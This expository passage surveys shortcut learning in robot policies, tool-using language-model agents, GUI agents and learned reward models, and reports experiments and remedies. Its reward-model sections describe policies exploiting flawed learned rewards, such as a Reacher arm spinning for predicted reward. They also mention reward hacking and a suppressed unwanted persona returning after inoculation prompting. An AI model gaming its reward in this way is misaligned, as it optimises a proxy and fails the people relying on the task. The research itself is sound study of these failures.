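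The team then reproduced the fault on a real arm with π0, a model from the company Physical Intelligence. They trained it further on 20 demonstrations of putting a tissue bag on a plate, all filmed by the left camera, and 20 of putting a snack bag on it, all filmed by the right camera. Both bags were on the table every time. When the instruction named the snack bag but the image came from the left camera, the arm reached for the tissue bag.

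### A crossed test

The experiment has four combinations of instruction and camera, and training covers only two of them.

| Instruction | Camera | Occurs in training? | Policy that follows the instruction | Policy that follows the camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue bag | Left | Yes | Tissue bag | Tissue bag |
| Snack bag | Right | Yes | Snack bag | Snack bag |
| Snack bag | Left | No | Snack bag | Tissue bag |
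| Tissue bag | Right | No | Tissue bag | Snack bag |

The last two rows show the crossed test. Unlike the total scores in Amidar and Pong, this test can distinguish a shortcut from general failure, because a policy that follows the camera angle should reach for a particular wrong bag.

A tester therefore needs both the success rate and a measure of how often the arm attempts the task associated with the cue. To measure these attempts, people watched videos of the trials and scored each trial 1 for clearly pursuing the wrong task, 0.5 for ambiguous behaviour and 0 for attempting the right task, even unsuccessfully. π0 had an average shortcut score of 0.6 and a success rate of 0.2. Ten trials with six clear shortcuts, two successes and two failed attempts at the right bag would give these figures.

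The camera angle is a spurious cue for choosing the task, but it matters for carrying the task out, because the policy has to convert an object's position in the image into a position in the room. In *Do You Know Where Your Camera Is?*, Jiang, Ji and colleagues (2025) found that policies often infer the camera's position from a static background, which fails when the camera or workspace moves. Giving the policy the camera's position as an extra input restored performance, so removing all viewpoint information would be a mistake.

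### Why pooled data links the camera to the task

Each laboratory that contributed to Open X-Embodiment mostly filmed its own few tasks in its own rooms. Xing and colleagues examined 27 of the datasets and found that most contain fewer than ten distinct tasks. Of 182,158 tasks, only 165 appear in more than one dataset. Images from different datasets also hardly overlap, so a policy can identify the dataset from the first frame, which leaves only a few possible tasks.

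They express this with two quantities from information theory. Entropy, H, measures in bits how unpredictable a variable is. A choice between two equally likely options has 1 bit of entropy, and a choice among eight has 3. Mutual information, I, is the number of bits that one variable reveals about another. If u is the task and v the viewpoint, the normalized mutual information is

Ī(u, v) = 2·I(u, v) / (H(u) + H(v))

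This is 0 if the two are independent and 1 if each determines the other.

Suppose two equally large datasets have no tasks or viewpoints in common, and the task and viewpoint vary independently within each dataset. The viewpoint then reveals which dataset an image came from but nothing more about the task, so I = 1 bit. The entropy of the task is its average entropy within the datasets, plus 1 bit for the choice of dataset:

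H(u) = ½[H(u₁) + H(u₂)] + 1

The same holds for v. If C is the sum of the four entropies within the datasets, H(u₁) + H(u₂) + H(v₁) + H(v₂), then

Ī(u, v) = 2 / (C/2 + 2) = 4 / (C + 4)

| Tasks in each dataset | Viewpoints in each dataset | C | Normalized mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 0.5 |
| 8 | 8 | 12 | 0.25 |

With more variety, the viewpoint predicts the exact task less well, but the two remain correlated. The mutual information before normalization is 1 bit in every row, and even in the last row the viewpoint rules out eight of the sixteen tasks. Removing the correlation requires datasets that overlap.

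### Changing the training data

To test this account, the team used LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. The arm had to put a bowl on a plate, and the tasks differed in where the bowl started. One group of starting positions was always seen from one range of camera angles, and another group from a different range. There was only one bowl, so a policy could succeed just by looking for it. A policy that relied on the camera angle reached for where the bowl had been during training.

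Under some conditions, three models relied entirely on the camera angle to choose the task and never succeeded in the crossed tests. Widening each range of angles, or moving the two ranges closer together, reduced this reliance in all three. The arm first stopped going to the wrong place and only later began to complete the right task.

Variety helped only if it was independent of the task. When the researchers increased the number of viewpoints from two to ten but gave each task its own, the success rate of one model, MiniVLA, fell to zero in the crossed tests. This result is consistent with the formula. With ten tasks split evenly between two viewpoints, C is 2 × log₂ 5 ≈ 4.6 and the normalized mutual information is about 0.46. The normalized mutual information rises to 1 when each task has its own viewpoint.

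On the real arm, they tried two remedies for the shortcut with the bags. The first added demonstrations with a third object, filmed by both cameras. The second used an image generator to show each existing demonstration from the other camera's position.

| Training data for π0 | Shortcut score | Success in crossed tests |
|---|---|---|
| Two bags, one camera each | 0.6 | 0.20 |
| With a third object, filmed by both cameras | 0 | 0.75 |
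| With generated views from the other camera | 0.15 | 0.55 |

The third object worked remarkably well, even though each bag still appeared from only one side. If the object had as many demonstrations as each bag, split evenly between the cameras, the normalized mutual information would fall only to about 0.52. A policy could still have used the instruction for the third object and the camera for the bags, but using the instruction every time was apparently easier to learn. The result resembles CoinRun's, where moving the coin in 2% of the training levels greatly weakened the shortcut. However, the robot arm result comes from only ten trials per condition.

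Editing the objects in the images also helped. In another experiment, a banana always appeared on a yellow tablecloth and a watermelon on a bare table, each with its own camera. A program cut the fruits out of the images and swapped them between scenes, which lowered the shortcut score from 0.8 to about 0.25.

*PerturBot* (Liu, Sima and colleagues, 2026) reports that more demonstrations of the same kind can raise task success without removing the shortcuts.

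Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead*, repeated the crossed test in LIBERO with their own model. The model never succeeded, and its shortcut score was 0.73. They then trained it on altered views and to predict a summary of the next few frames that stays the same when the view changes. Success rose to 0.58 and the shortcut score fell to 0.05. In a separate test with new camera positions, training on altered views alone gave 39.3% success, and adding the prediction raised this to 68.4%.

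### Different models trained on the same data

In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) found that models trained on the same demonstrations differed widely in how often they took the shortcut, which suggests that the data aren't the whole explanation. They trained several models on two LIBERO tasks filmed from widely separated angles, then ran crossed tests. They counted a shortcut when the gripper first closed nearer to the wrong bowl position than to the right one.

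The shortcut rate was 99% for π0 and 100% for both its successor π0.5 and MiniVLA, but 0% for SmolVLA, which is much smaller than π0. Replacing SmolVLA's vision-language model with an earlier version raised its rate to 45%. Among the SmolVLA variants, the one with PaliGemma, the vision-language model inside π0, relied most on the camera angle. The vision-language model with the best average benchmark results also produced a policy with a high shortcut rate, so good general performance did not prevent the shortcut.

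SmolVLA was hardly a success, though. It completed only 10% of the crossed tests, so it usually failed in some other way.

### Measuring the shortcut inside the network

Gerigk and colleagues also looked for a way to detect the shortcut without running the robot. Their measure, the action margin, uses the numbers in the network's last layer from which it computes the movement. Let h(x) be the average of these numbers for a crossed case x, such as the snack bag instruction with the left camera. Let c_task be the average for the training combination with the same instruction, and c_cue the average for the one with the same camera. Then

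m(x) = (‖h(x) − c_task‖ − ‖h(x) − c_cue‖) / ‖c_task − c_cue‖

The double bars mean distance. If h(x) is 8 units from c_task and 4 from c_cue, and those two are 10 apart, the margin is (8 − 4)/10 = 0.4. The margin is positive when the network's state is closer to c_cue, the state for the cue's task, and negative when it is closer to c_task, the state for the instructed task.

The researchers computed the margin from the first frame of each recording, for seven models at three camera separations. They then ranked these 21 combinations by margin and by shortcut rate. Kendall's tau between the two rankings was 0.83, where 1 means they agree on every pair and 0 means they are unrelated. The relationship is strong, but the 21 results are not independent, because each model appears three times and all the tests use the same two tasks. The measure also requires a tester who already suspects the cue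 and can vary it independently of the task.

Attention knockout shows where the cue enters the calculation. These networks represent patches of the image, words and planned movements as separate units called tokens. In each layer, tokens take in information from one another, with weights called attention. The experimenters picked one layer and stopped the action tokens from attending to one source, such as the image or the instruction. They then measured the change in the margin:

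Δm = m_full − m_knockout

A positive value means the source had been pushing the network towards the cue's task. In the three models examined, the image did this in the early layers. In SmolVLA, the instruction strongly counteracted this in later layers. In the models more prone to the shortcut, the instruction's correction was weak or even pushed towards the cue's task.

### Task scrubbing

These findings suggested making the image a less convenient guide to the task during training. Task scrubbing adds a small classifier that tries to identify the task from the image features alone. As with the adversary that removed the previous action from driving policies, the rest of the training works against it. The total loss is

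L = L_action + w · L_task

L_action is the error in predicting the demonstrated movement, L_task is the classifier's error, and w is a weight. The classifier learns to reduce L_task. Gradient reversal flips the sign of the classifier's training signal before it reaches the layers that process the image, so training changes those layers to increase L_task.

The method doesn't erase the cue, since a new classifier could still identify the task from the image features after training. Gerigk and colleagues argue that the features are an unreliable guide to the task because they keep changing during training, while the instruction stays the same. The table gives averages over three training runs in LIBERO with the widest camera separation.

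| Model | Shortcut rate, ordinary training | Shortcut rate, scrubbing | Crossed success, ordinary training | Crossed success, scrubbing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 0% | 0% | 10% | 73% |
| SmolVLA, earlier vision-language model | 45% | 0% | 4% | 64% |
| SmolVLA, untrained action expert | 17% | 0% | 4% | 64% |
| MiniVLA | 100% | 0% | 0% | 26% |
| π0 | 99% | 0% | 0% | 48% |
| π0.5 | 100% | 28% | 0% | 28% |

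For π0.5, scrubbing worked in two runs, but in the third the shortcut rate stayed at about 90%. Its success on the familiar combinations also fell, from 66% to 45%.

In another simulator, the robot had to put a block on a mat to the left or right, and the cue was the background colour. After ordinary training, SmolVLA never took the shortcut and the other four models always did. Scrubbing eliminated the shortcut in three of those four and reduced it to 39% in π0.5. But in two of the models, success on familiar combinations fell by about 40 percentage points or more.

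The real-robot task was to put a cup on one of two targets. In training, a purple cup always went left, with a blue towel in the background, and a green cup always went right, with no towel. SmolVLA took the shortcut in 27.5% of crossed trials, and the version with the earlier vision-language model did so in all of them. Scrubbing reduced both rates to zero and raised success to 92.5% and 100%, respectively. When cup colour was the only cue, shortcut behaviour was rare even without scrubbing. These figures come from one training run per condition.

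One obstacle to using the method more widely is choosing w. The researchers chose it for each model and setting partly by its results in crossed tests, which required knowing the cue. They also tested only pairs of tasks, and the classifier needs a task label for every demonstration.

A simpler remedy would be to penalize the action tokens directly for attending to the image. To see how this changed the balance between the two inputs, the team used

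language share = |S_L| / (|S_L| + |S_V|)

S_L is how far the last layer's state moves between the two tasks when only the instruction changes, and S_V is the same distance when only the visual cue changes. The penalty raised the language share above 90% in every model tested, but π0 still took the shortcut in 68% of crossed tests and π0.5 in 79%. A high language share therefore does not guarantee that the arm will follow the instruction.

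### Asking people to mark what matters

The person giving a demonstration usually knows which objects matter. *GABRIL* used eye tracking to capture some of this knowledge in Atari games. Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues (2025), in *CIVIL*, ask for it directly. Before demonstrating, people attach small printed markers to the important objects, and while demonstrating they describe what they are doing, as in "pick up the cup". Training then has two phases:

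1. A program finds the marked and mentioned objects and blacks out the rest of each image. An encoder turns the masked images into a short list of features, some of which have to match the markers' positions. A policy learns to predict the person's actions from these features.
2. A second encoder learns to produce the same features from the full images, with the markers digitally removed. It minimizes Σ‖f(x, y′) − c(x, y)‖², where f is the first encoder, c the second, x the state of the arm, y the full image and y′ the masked one.

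The finished robot uses the second encoder, so it needs no markers or spoken descriptions.

The experimenters trained a real robot arm on data with misleading correlations. A yellow cup always stood behind the red button that the robot had to press, and a tomato can was always in view when the pan held vegetables to stir. They removed these correlations for the tests. CIVIL did better in all four tasks than two other methods, one that used images of the relevant objects and one that used language.

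In the second phase, the second encoder could learn to locate the button by the yellow cup, which is still behind it in the full images. Dai and colleagues can counter this with "play data", extra images of new arrangements with markers and descriptions but no demonstrated actions. In two of their three simulated tasks, they used as much play data as demonstration data but did not give it to most of the competing methods. Some of CIVIL's advantage in those tasks may therefore come from training on more arrangements.

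In a user study, ten people had five minutes to teach the robot to put a cup under a coffee machine. They gave about 11 demonstrations without markers and descriptions, or about 9 with them. Policies trained on seven minutes of the pooled data succeeded in over 77% of tests with CIVIL and about 40% with plain cloning. The extra information more than made up for the fewer demonstrations, at least for this group, eight of whom had interacted with robots before. A person can still mention an irrelevant object or forget to mark a relevant one.

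### Data or architecture?

Some of the best evidence that data matters comes from deleting the instruction. *When Vision Overrides Language* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested this in LIBERO, where OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 normally succeed about 97% of the time. Without an instruction, they still succeeded in 69.1% and 51.7% of trials, respectively. In the one group of tasks that all share the same scene, removing the instruction cut success from about 98% to about 10%. These models can use language, but they depend on it much less when the scene reveals the task. *LangForce* (2026) reports a similar result on 24 other tasks, where a model trained without instructions succeeded 44.6% of the time and one trained with them 47.8%.

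But π0 scored only 18.5% on the same tasks without instructions, so the model matters too. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *APT*, trace part of the problem to the action expert, which normally starts with random weights. A demonstration contains many images and movements but only one sentence, so an untrained action expert easily learns to predict movements from images alone. They first trained the action expert on images and movements without any language, then added the instructions. In a pick-and-place test with unseen objects, this raised the success rate of an otherwise similar model from 56% to 84%. The background-colour test by Gerigk and colleagues is consistent with this, since SmolVLA always took the shortcut with an untrained action expert but never with a pretrained one.

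Further training can also damage what a model already knows. In *Breaking Lock-In* (Huang, Shao and colleagues, 2026), a policy learned from 100 demonstrations to put a green mug on a plate, and in testing was told to use a red or blue one. Penalizing changes to the part of the network that processes images raised success from 9 to 19 out of 20.

The two explanations are compatible because the data determines which cues predict the task, while the model and its earlier training affect which of those cues the policy uses. But a model that ignores one cue may follow another. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, asked six models for a different object in a familiar scene. SmolVLA, which had ignored the camera angle in the crossed tests, went to where the scene's original task had been. π0 and, in most trials, π0.5 went to where the requested object had been in training,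 even though it was now somewhere else.

The π models were therefore responding to the instruction, but they used it to recall a location. Strengthening the influence of language could make this worse. When Zhang and colleagues moved the target object, π0.5 reached it in 29 of 200 trials. This rose to 64 when they blocked the action tokens' direct access to the instruction but still let the instruction influence how the network processed the image. It fell to zero when they blocked the route through the image instead. With the objects in their usual places, π0.5 reached the target in 199 of 200 trials even without direct access to the instruction, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the conflict.

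## Language-model agents that choose a tool from a tag in the prompt

The robot policies above inferred their task from the camera view, even though an instruction named the task. Agents that work entirely in text can make a similar mistake. A language model, a network trained to predict text, becomes an agent when a program carries out some of what it writes. For example, if the model writes a query between two search markers, the program runs the search and adds the results to the model's input. The model can then search again, run code or give its answer.

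In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language-model agent would choose its tool based on an irrelevant tag in the prompt. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on 500 factual questions, which usually call for a web search, and 500 maths problems, which usually call for Python code. In each training run, they added one tag to every question of one kind and left the other kind unchanged.

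Three of the tags suggested searching: the source label WEB_INDEX_742, the word REFERENCE in brackets, and an instruction to put the final answer between "answer" markers, a format common in systems that search before they answer. Another three suggested programming: the header of a notebook cell, the opening line of a Python script, and the word CODE in brackets. All six are artifacts, because the question alone determines which tool would help.

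The training method, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), has the model answer each question eight times and makes the better-than-average attempts more likely. A correct final answer earned 1 point and a wrong one 0, whichever tools the model used.

### The same question with and without the tag

To measure the shortcut, the researchers put each test question to the agent twice, once with the tag and once without. If x is the question, a the tag and π the rate at which the agent calls a tool, the measure for searching is

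Δ = π(search | x, a) − π(search | x)

The two versions differ only in the tag, so Δ measures the effect of changing the tag. For maths problems this is also a crossed test, because the search-related tags appeared only with factual questions in training. The maths problems came from DeepMath, the source of the training problems, and from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems that the agent had not trained on.

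| Tag on factual questions in training | DeepMath search rate, with and without tag | Δ | GSM8K search rate, with and without tag | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer format | 23.4%, 1.7% | +21.7 | 9.5%, 0.0% | +9.5 |
| WEB_INDEX_742 | 22.6%, 2.7% | +19.9 | 40.1%, 0.9% | +39.2 |
| REFERENCE | 9.5%, 1.8% | +7.7 | 21.3%, 1.2% | +20.1 |

Adding a tag raised the search rate by at most 1.8 points in the untrained model and in agents trained on the same questions without tags, so the wording of the tags can't explain these searches by itself.

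### Why correct answers hide the fault

An agent that searches the web for help with a math problem can ignore the results and still get the answer right. With the WEB_INDEX_742 tag, the search rate on GSM8K rose from 0.9% to 40.1%, but accuracy fell only from 84.4% to 83.0%, so a tester who checked only the answers would hardly notice the difference. Training doesn't separate the two cases either, because a correct answer gets the same reward with or without a useless search.

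The shortcut can lower accuracy, though. With the answer-format tag, accuracy fell from 93.4% to 81.6% on GSM8K and from 57.4% to 48.8% on DeepMath. The format itself probably caused some of the DeepMath loss, since it also lowered accuracy by about 5 points in an agent trained without tags.

Useless searches did not affect the reward, which may also explain why the shortcut persisted despite many counterexamples. Yang and colleagues varied the share of factual questions among the training questions that carried the answer-format tag.

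| Tagged questions that were factual | Δ on DeepMath | Δ on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | +21.7 | +9.5 |
| 90% | +12.1 | +9.0 |
| 80% | +11.7 | +8.4 |
| 70% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 60% | +1.4 | 0.0 |
| 50% | +2.1 | +0.7 |

In CoinRun, a few counterexamples were enough, but an agent that ran past a moved coin lost its reward, whereas an agent that searched needlessly on a tagged maths problem often lost nothing. The sudden drop between 80% and 70% suggests a threshold, but its position is uncertain because the estimate comes from one tag and one training run at each level.

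### Does competence make agents more susceptible?

The programming tags had almost no effect when paired with the maths problems. On factual questions, they raised the rate of Python calls by at most 5.2 points, and agents trained without tags showed increases just as large. Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to how well the agent learned each task. Over 30 training steps, its accuracy on held-out factual questions rose from about 45% to 75%, while its maths accuracy stayed between 45% and 50%. They conclude that an agent links a tag to a tool only once it has learned to use that tool reliably, and that more capable agents may therefore be more susceptible.

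The programming tags might also have failed because they were weaker hints. To check, the researchers swapped the tags, putting the programming tags on factual questions and the search tags on maths problems. The table gives the range of Δ for the tool that the tagged questions needed, measured on the other kind of question.

| Tagged questions in training | Search-related tags | Programming tags |
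|---|---|---|
| Factual (accuracy rose) | +7.7 to +39.2 | 0.0 to +3.5 |
| Maths (accuracy stayed flat) | −1.2 to +2.2 | −0.3 to +5.2 |

Competence alone clearly doesn't make the agent take the shortcut. The agent learned the factual task in both cells of the top row but took the shortcut in only one, so the tag also had to fit the tool. It is harder to say whether competence is necessary, because the agent improved at only one of the two tasks, which also differ in subject and tool. Testing this would require a maths task that has a programming tag and at which the agent improves.

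Even if the explanation is broadly right, "competence" may be the wrong word. The untrained model already solved 58% of the DeepMath test problems, so the flat curve shows that training changed little, not that the model was bad at maths. Reinforcement learning links a tag to a tool by rewarding calls made while the tag is present, which works only if those calls raise the reward. On that account, the risk comes from learning a skill while the tag is present, and an agent that had already learned to search well might be fairly safe. Measuring Δ throughout training, or adding the tags only after the agent had learned to search, would help to decide between the two accounts.

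Each condition also had only one training run. Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training*, found that tool-calling results can depend heavily on the random seed and the system prompt, so differences of 3 or 4 points mean little. The main effect is more reliable because it appeared with three different tags in three separate runs.

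### A penalty for unneeded calls

As a remedy, Yang and colleagues had a second language model, GPT-5 Nano, judge every tool call during training. It received the question, the name of the tool and what the agent had sent to it, and decided whether the call was necessary. The new reward was

r = (1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0) − 0.5 × (number of unnecessary calls)

A correct answer with two unnecessary searches thus earns nothing, the same as a wrong answer with no searches.

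With this penalty, the search rate on tagged maths problems fell to 0.3% or less for all three search tags. Accuracy on tagged GSM8K problems was 91.8% to 92.8%, compared with 81.6% to 86.4% for agents trained with the tags but no penalty.

However, the results for penalized agents cover only maths problems, where the ideal number of searches is zero, so an agent that never searches would do just as well. Results on factual questions are needed to tell whether the penalty teaches an agent when to search or only to search less.

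The penalty's effect also depends on the judge. Suppose an agent answers 55% of factual questions correctly with one search and 25% without. If the judge wrongly marks a share p of these searches as unnecessary, the average reward is 0.55 − 0.5p with searching and 0.25 without, so searching is better only if p is below 60%. Yang and colleagues don't report how often the judge was right. The judge's instructions also count a call as necessary only if "a competent model" could not do without it, and they exclude calls made to double-check. A small model may need Python for a calculation that a stronger one could do unaided, and the penalty would discourage it from using the tool. The judge may also rely on spurious cues, as reward models do when they favour long or flattering answers.

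### Sentence patterns, tool lists and screen positions

Language models can also use grammar as a cue. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) trained language models of three sizes to complete facts, such as which country a city is in. Each type of fact had its own sentence pattern, a fixed sequence of parts of speech. When they put facts into another type's pattern, accuracy fell from 93% to 42% in the smallest model and from 94% to 40% in the largest, which had 13 times as many parameters. When they kept the usual pattern but replaced key words with their opposites, the models still gave the original answer at least 90% of the time. Size made no consistent difference, so the results don't support the idea that general capability makes models more susceptible.

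An agent can also depend on prompt formatting that doesn't predict reward. In *Reinforcement Learning for Aligning Large Language Models Agents with Interactive Environments*, Aissi, Romac and colleagues (2024) trained language-model agents on two text-based tasks with a single prompt layout. Success fell by around 30% in some cases when they presented the same information in a different layout. They call this prompt overfitting, by analogy with Song and colleagues' results in Sonic. But a layout that never changes during training can't be correlated with reward, so this looks more like trouble with unfamiliar input than reliance on a shortcut.

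The agents' internal representations of different situations in the same layout were almost identical, with a similarity of about 0.99, while those of the same situation in two layouts had a similarity of only 0.38 to 0.54. Aissi and colleagues therefore added a training term that pulls together the representations of one situation in different layouts and pushes apart those of different situations. In a layout that was new to the agents, the smallest model then succeeded 92% of the time, compared with 77% after ordinary training on four layouts.

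When several tools can do the same job, models often favour one of them or pick from the top of the list. *BiasBusters* (Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues, 2025) showed that training can create part of such a preference. After extra training on text full of references to one of five interchangeable tools, a model chose that tool 12.8% of the time, up from 0.6% but still below the 20% an even split would give. Larger models were less biased in the paper's tests. As a remedy, a separate model listed the suitable tools and a program picked one at random, so that a tool's description and place in the list no longer affected the choice among them.

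Agents that operate a computer can choose a button by its position on the screen instead of its function. In *GUI-Perturbed*, Wang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) asked three models to click on a given element in a screenshot of a web page. Zooming out to 70% lowered their accuracy by 3 to 8 points, and some clicks landed on whatever was now in the target's old position. This suggests that the models had memorized positions, but the researchers don't report how many errors were like this, and smaller buttons are also harder to hit. Light retraining on restyled and rescaled pages didn't help.

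Restyling the pages switched nearly 15% of the outcomes between hit and miss. The gains and losses almost cancelled out, so most of the effect didn't show in the overall score, as with the useless searches.

Prominence also influences agents. In *How do Visual Attributes Influence Web Agents?*, Yu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that giving an item a coloured background, without changing its content, made agents click it more often, by 11.7 points on average. They did not test whether the agents learned this preference because prominent items were correlated with reward in training.

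### Naming the false cue during training

Most remedies so far change the data, the input or the reward. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, instead kept the misleading examples and told the model about the cue. They trained a language model to rate restaurant reviews from 0 to 4, with a list of each review's topics in the prompt. In the training data, every review that mentioned ambiance had a rating of 3 or 4, and every other review had 0, 1 or 2. The test data reversed this pattern.

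The researchers added a sentence to each training prompt saying that reviews in the ambiance category have higher ratings, then left it out during testing. The best version recovered most of the accuracy lost to the false cue. Sentences that named food or shoe size instead of ambiance helped much less, so the benefit came from naming the right cue.

Their explanation is that the sentence already produces the behaviour the data calls for, which leaves training with less to change. Let T* be the degree of reliance on the cue that best fits the data, and T_s the reliance that the untrained model shows when the prompt contains the sentence. Training then changes the model's reliance on the cue, without the sentence, by

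k · (T* − T_s)

where k is the fraction of the change that carries over to prompts without the sentence. To take invented numbers, suppose T* is 90% and the untrained model's reliance is 10% without the sentence and 80% with it. If k = 1, ordinary training adds 80 points of reliance and training with the sentence adds only 10. The results fit this account, since the sentences that made the untrained model rely most on ambiance also tended to give the best protection, with a correlation of 0.90.

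The method works only if developers know the cue beforehand, and the sentence added to the training prompt can itself become a cue. When the test prompt mentioned the link between ambiance and ratings, the inoculated model relied on that link more than a model trained without the sentence. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that an unwanted persona suppressed this way can return when prompts resemble the training prompt, including some that ask for the opposite. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues, 2026) reports that similar wording only partly predicts which prompts bring the persona back, and that the risk is higher when a prompt puts the network into an internal state similar to the one produced by the training prompt.

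The restaurant experiment also used supervised learning, while the tool-using agents learned from reward. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026), which reviews later work, describes the protection against reward hacking in reinforcement learning as only partial. Naming the tag might therefore help less when an agent learns by trial and error which tool to call.

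## Reward functions that read the score display

The tool-using agents earned a point for each correct answer, and a program could check the answers. When nobody can write such a program, a reward model has to supply the reward, and it can rely on an artifact just as a policy can.

A shortcut in a reward model can do more harm than one in a policy, which fails when something happens to break the correlation. Training a policy on the faulty reward model tends to break the correlation itself, because training favours whatever behaviour gets the highest predicted reward, including behaviour that never occurred in the recordings.

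Suppose the true reward for a robot arm is its progress p, from 0 to 10, and the reward model has learned p + 0.05v, where v is the arm's velocity. In the recordings, v stays between −1 and 1, so the model's error never exceeds 0.05 and it ranks almost every pair of recordings correctly. But an arm that spins at v = 400 and makes no progress gets a predicted reward of 20, about twice the reward for doing the task perfectly.

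### The score in Seaquest and the ball in Breakout

In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) trained networks to predict the reward in Atari games from the last four frames. The labels, 1 when the player scored and 0 otherwise, came from the game itself, so human error could not explain any faults in the networks' predictions. They then used the blurring method of Greydanus and colleagues to see which parts of the screen affected the predicted reward.

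The network's reward prediction depended mostly on the score display in Seaquest and mostly on the ball in Breakout, because the two games update their displays at different times. Seaquest updates the displayed score in the same step as the reward, so the network only has to detect that the digits have changed, without being able to read them. Breakout updates the display one step later, which is too late to help, so the network had to use the ball's position and direction.

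The displayed score is like the brake light in the driving example, because it is an effect of what the network is supposed to predict. In Breakout, a one-step delay was enough to make the score useless as a shortcut.

To test this, Michaud and colleagues removed the score from the screen without retraining the reward models. The Breakout model's output hardly changed, but the Seaquest model's became much noisier. They also trained agents with PPO for 10 million steps on either the true reward or the learned one. The table gives the true return in each case.

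| Game | Trained on true reward | Trained on learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Seaquest, score visible | 1,746 | 712 |
| Seaquest, score removed | 934 | 540 |
| Breakout, score visible | 360.3 | 141.9 |
| Breakout, score removed | 258.5 | 90.1 |

The fall from 712 to 540 may not be entirely due to the reward model losing the score. Removing the score reduced the Seaquest agents' return by 24% with the learned reward, but by 47% with the true reward, which had not changed. Breakout agents also lost return, although their reward model did not use the score. The agents may have used the score themselves, or the differences may be partly luck, since there is only one figure per condition. The experiment does show that a reward model can lose its main cue and still train an agent that plays better than at random.

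### A changed output and an unchanged policy

Michaud and colleagues also studied a small grid in which an agent earned 1 point for covering a goal block that appeared at random in the top left or bottom right corner. The reward model received an image from before each move and one from after it. Gradient saliency showed that the model depended almost entirely on the second image, which was odd because that image no longer shows where the goal was once the agent covers it.

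They guessed that the model had learned to output 0 if a goal was visible and 1 if not. To check, they created images that could not occur in the game. With no goal, the output was close to 1, although the agent had reached nothing. With two goals, one of them covered by the agent, the output was close to 0. With many goals, it was a large negative number. The model was penalizing visible goals instead of rewarding the agent for reaching one.

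They then trained agents on this reward in a grid that always had two goals. Its outputs were now wrong nearly everywhere, but the agents did almost as well as those trained on the true reward.

A simplified version of the rule, in which the output is 1 minus the number of visible goals, shows why. With one goal in the grid, covering it raises the output from 0 to 1, and with two, covering one raises it from −1 to 0. The second goal lowers both values by 1, but reaching a goal is still worth one point more than not reaching one. The real outputs in the two-goal grid were about 0 on a goal and slightly negative elsewhere, so the output was still higher on a goal, but by less than one point.

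Other changes also leave the best policy alone. One is multiplying every reward by the same positive number. Another, called potential shaping, replaces the reward R with

R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where s and s′ are the states before and after the move, γ is the discount on later rewards, and Φ is any function of the state. When we add up the discounted rewards, the Φ added at one step cancels the Φ subtracted at the next. Only the starting state's Φ remains, and no action can change that. By contrast, swapping the rewards of the best and second-best states may barely alter the numbers but can send the agent to the wrong place.

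Saliency maps and output comparisons treat all changes in output alike, so they raise false alarms when used to audit a reward model. Michaud and colleagues call the methods conservative for this reason. The reward rule learned in the grid was still dangerous. If the grid contained an object that deleted all the goals, an agent trained on the learned reward would go straight to it and earn nothing.

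### Learning a reward from comparisons

Michaud and colleagues had the true reward to use as labels. When nobody can supply it, a common substitute is to show people two recordings and ask which is better. The Bradley-Terry model turns such choices into training data for a reward model. If r(A) and r(B) are the total predicted rewards of recordings A and B, the probability that a person prefers B is

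P(B preferred to A) = exp(r(B)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

For example, if r(A) = 1 and r(B) = 3, the probability is e³ / (e + e³) ≈ 88%.

Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Each choice shows only which recording was better, not why, so the network can fit the choices using any feature that tends to be higher in the better recording.

Tien and colleagues tested reward models trained on pairwise comparisons in three simulated robot tasks. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm moves its fingertip to a target. In the other two, a robot feeds a person with a spoon or scratches an itch on the person's arm. The researchers recorded an expert policy with anywhere from none to all of its actions replaced by random ones, and used the true reward to decide which recording in each pair was better. They trained each reward model on 52,326 comparisons, tested it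 on 1,770 comparisons between other recordings, and then used it to train a policy for a million steps.

| Task | Test accuracy of reward model | Success, learned reward | Success, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

A policy could also fail because reinforcement learning did not find the behaviour that the reward favoured. To rule this out, Tien and colleagues used the learned reward to score two policies, one trained on it and one trained on the true reward. In Reacher, the first scored 45.0 and the second, which was a far better policy, scored 3.4. The scores were 277 and 124 in Feeding, and 16.6 and 10.3 in itch scratching. Training had therefore succeeded in optimising the learned reward, and the policies failed because that reward was wrong.

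The data was less varied than the number of comparisons suggests. The comparisons were all the possible pairs of just 324 recordings, and every recording showed the same expert with varying amounts of random movement mixed in. Many features get worse as the movement becomes more random, so a reward model can rank these recordings well without having identified the features that matter.

### What the policies did with the errors

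The Reacher policy folded its arm and spun. The true reward depends only on the distance to the target and the force used, but faster rotation was slightly correlated with higher reward in the recordings, so the reward model gave speed a small positive weight. The policy could then raise its predicted reward far beyond anything in the data by spinning much faster than any arm in the recordings, as in the invented example above.

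Removing the irrelevant inputs, such as joint angles and speeds, greatly improved the Reacher policy but only slightly improved the model's test accuracy. Each input removed helped the policy by about the same amount. The policy also stayed closer to the states in the recordings.

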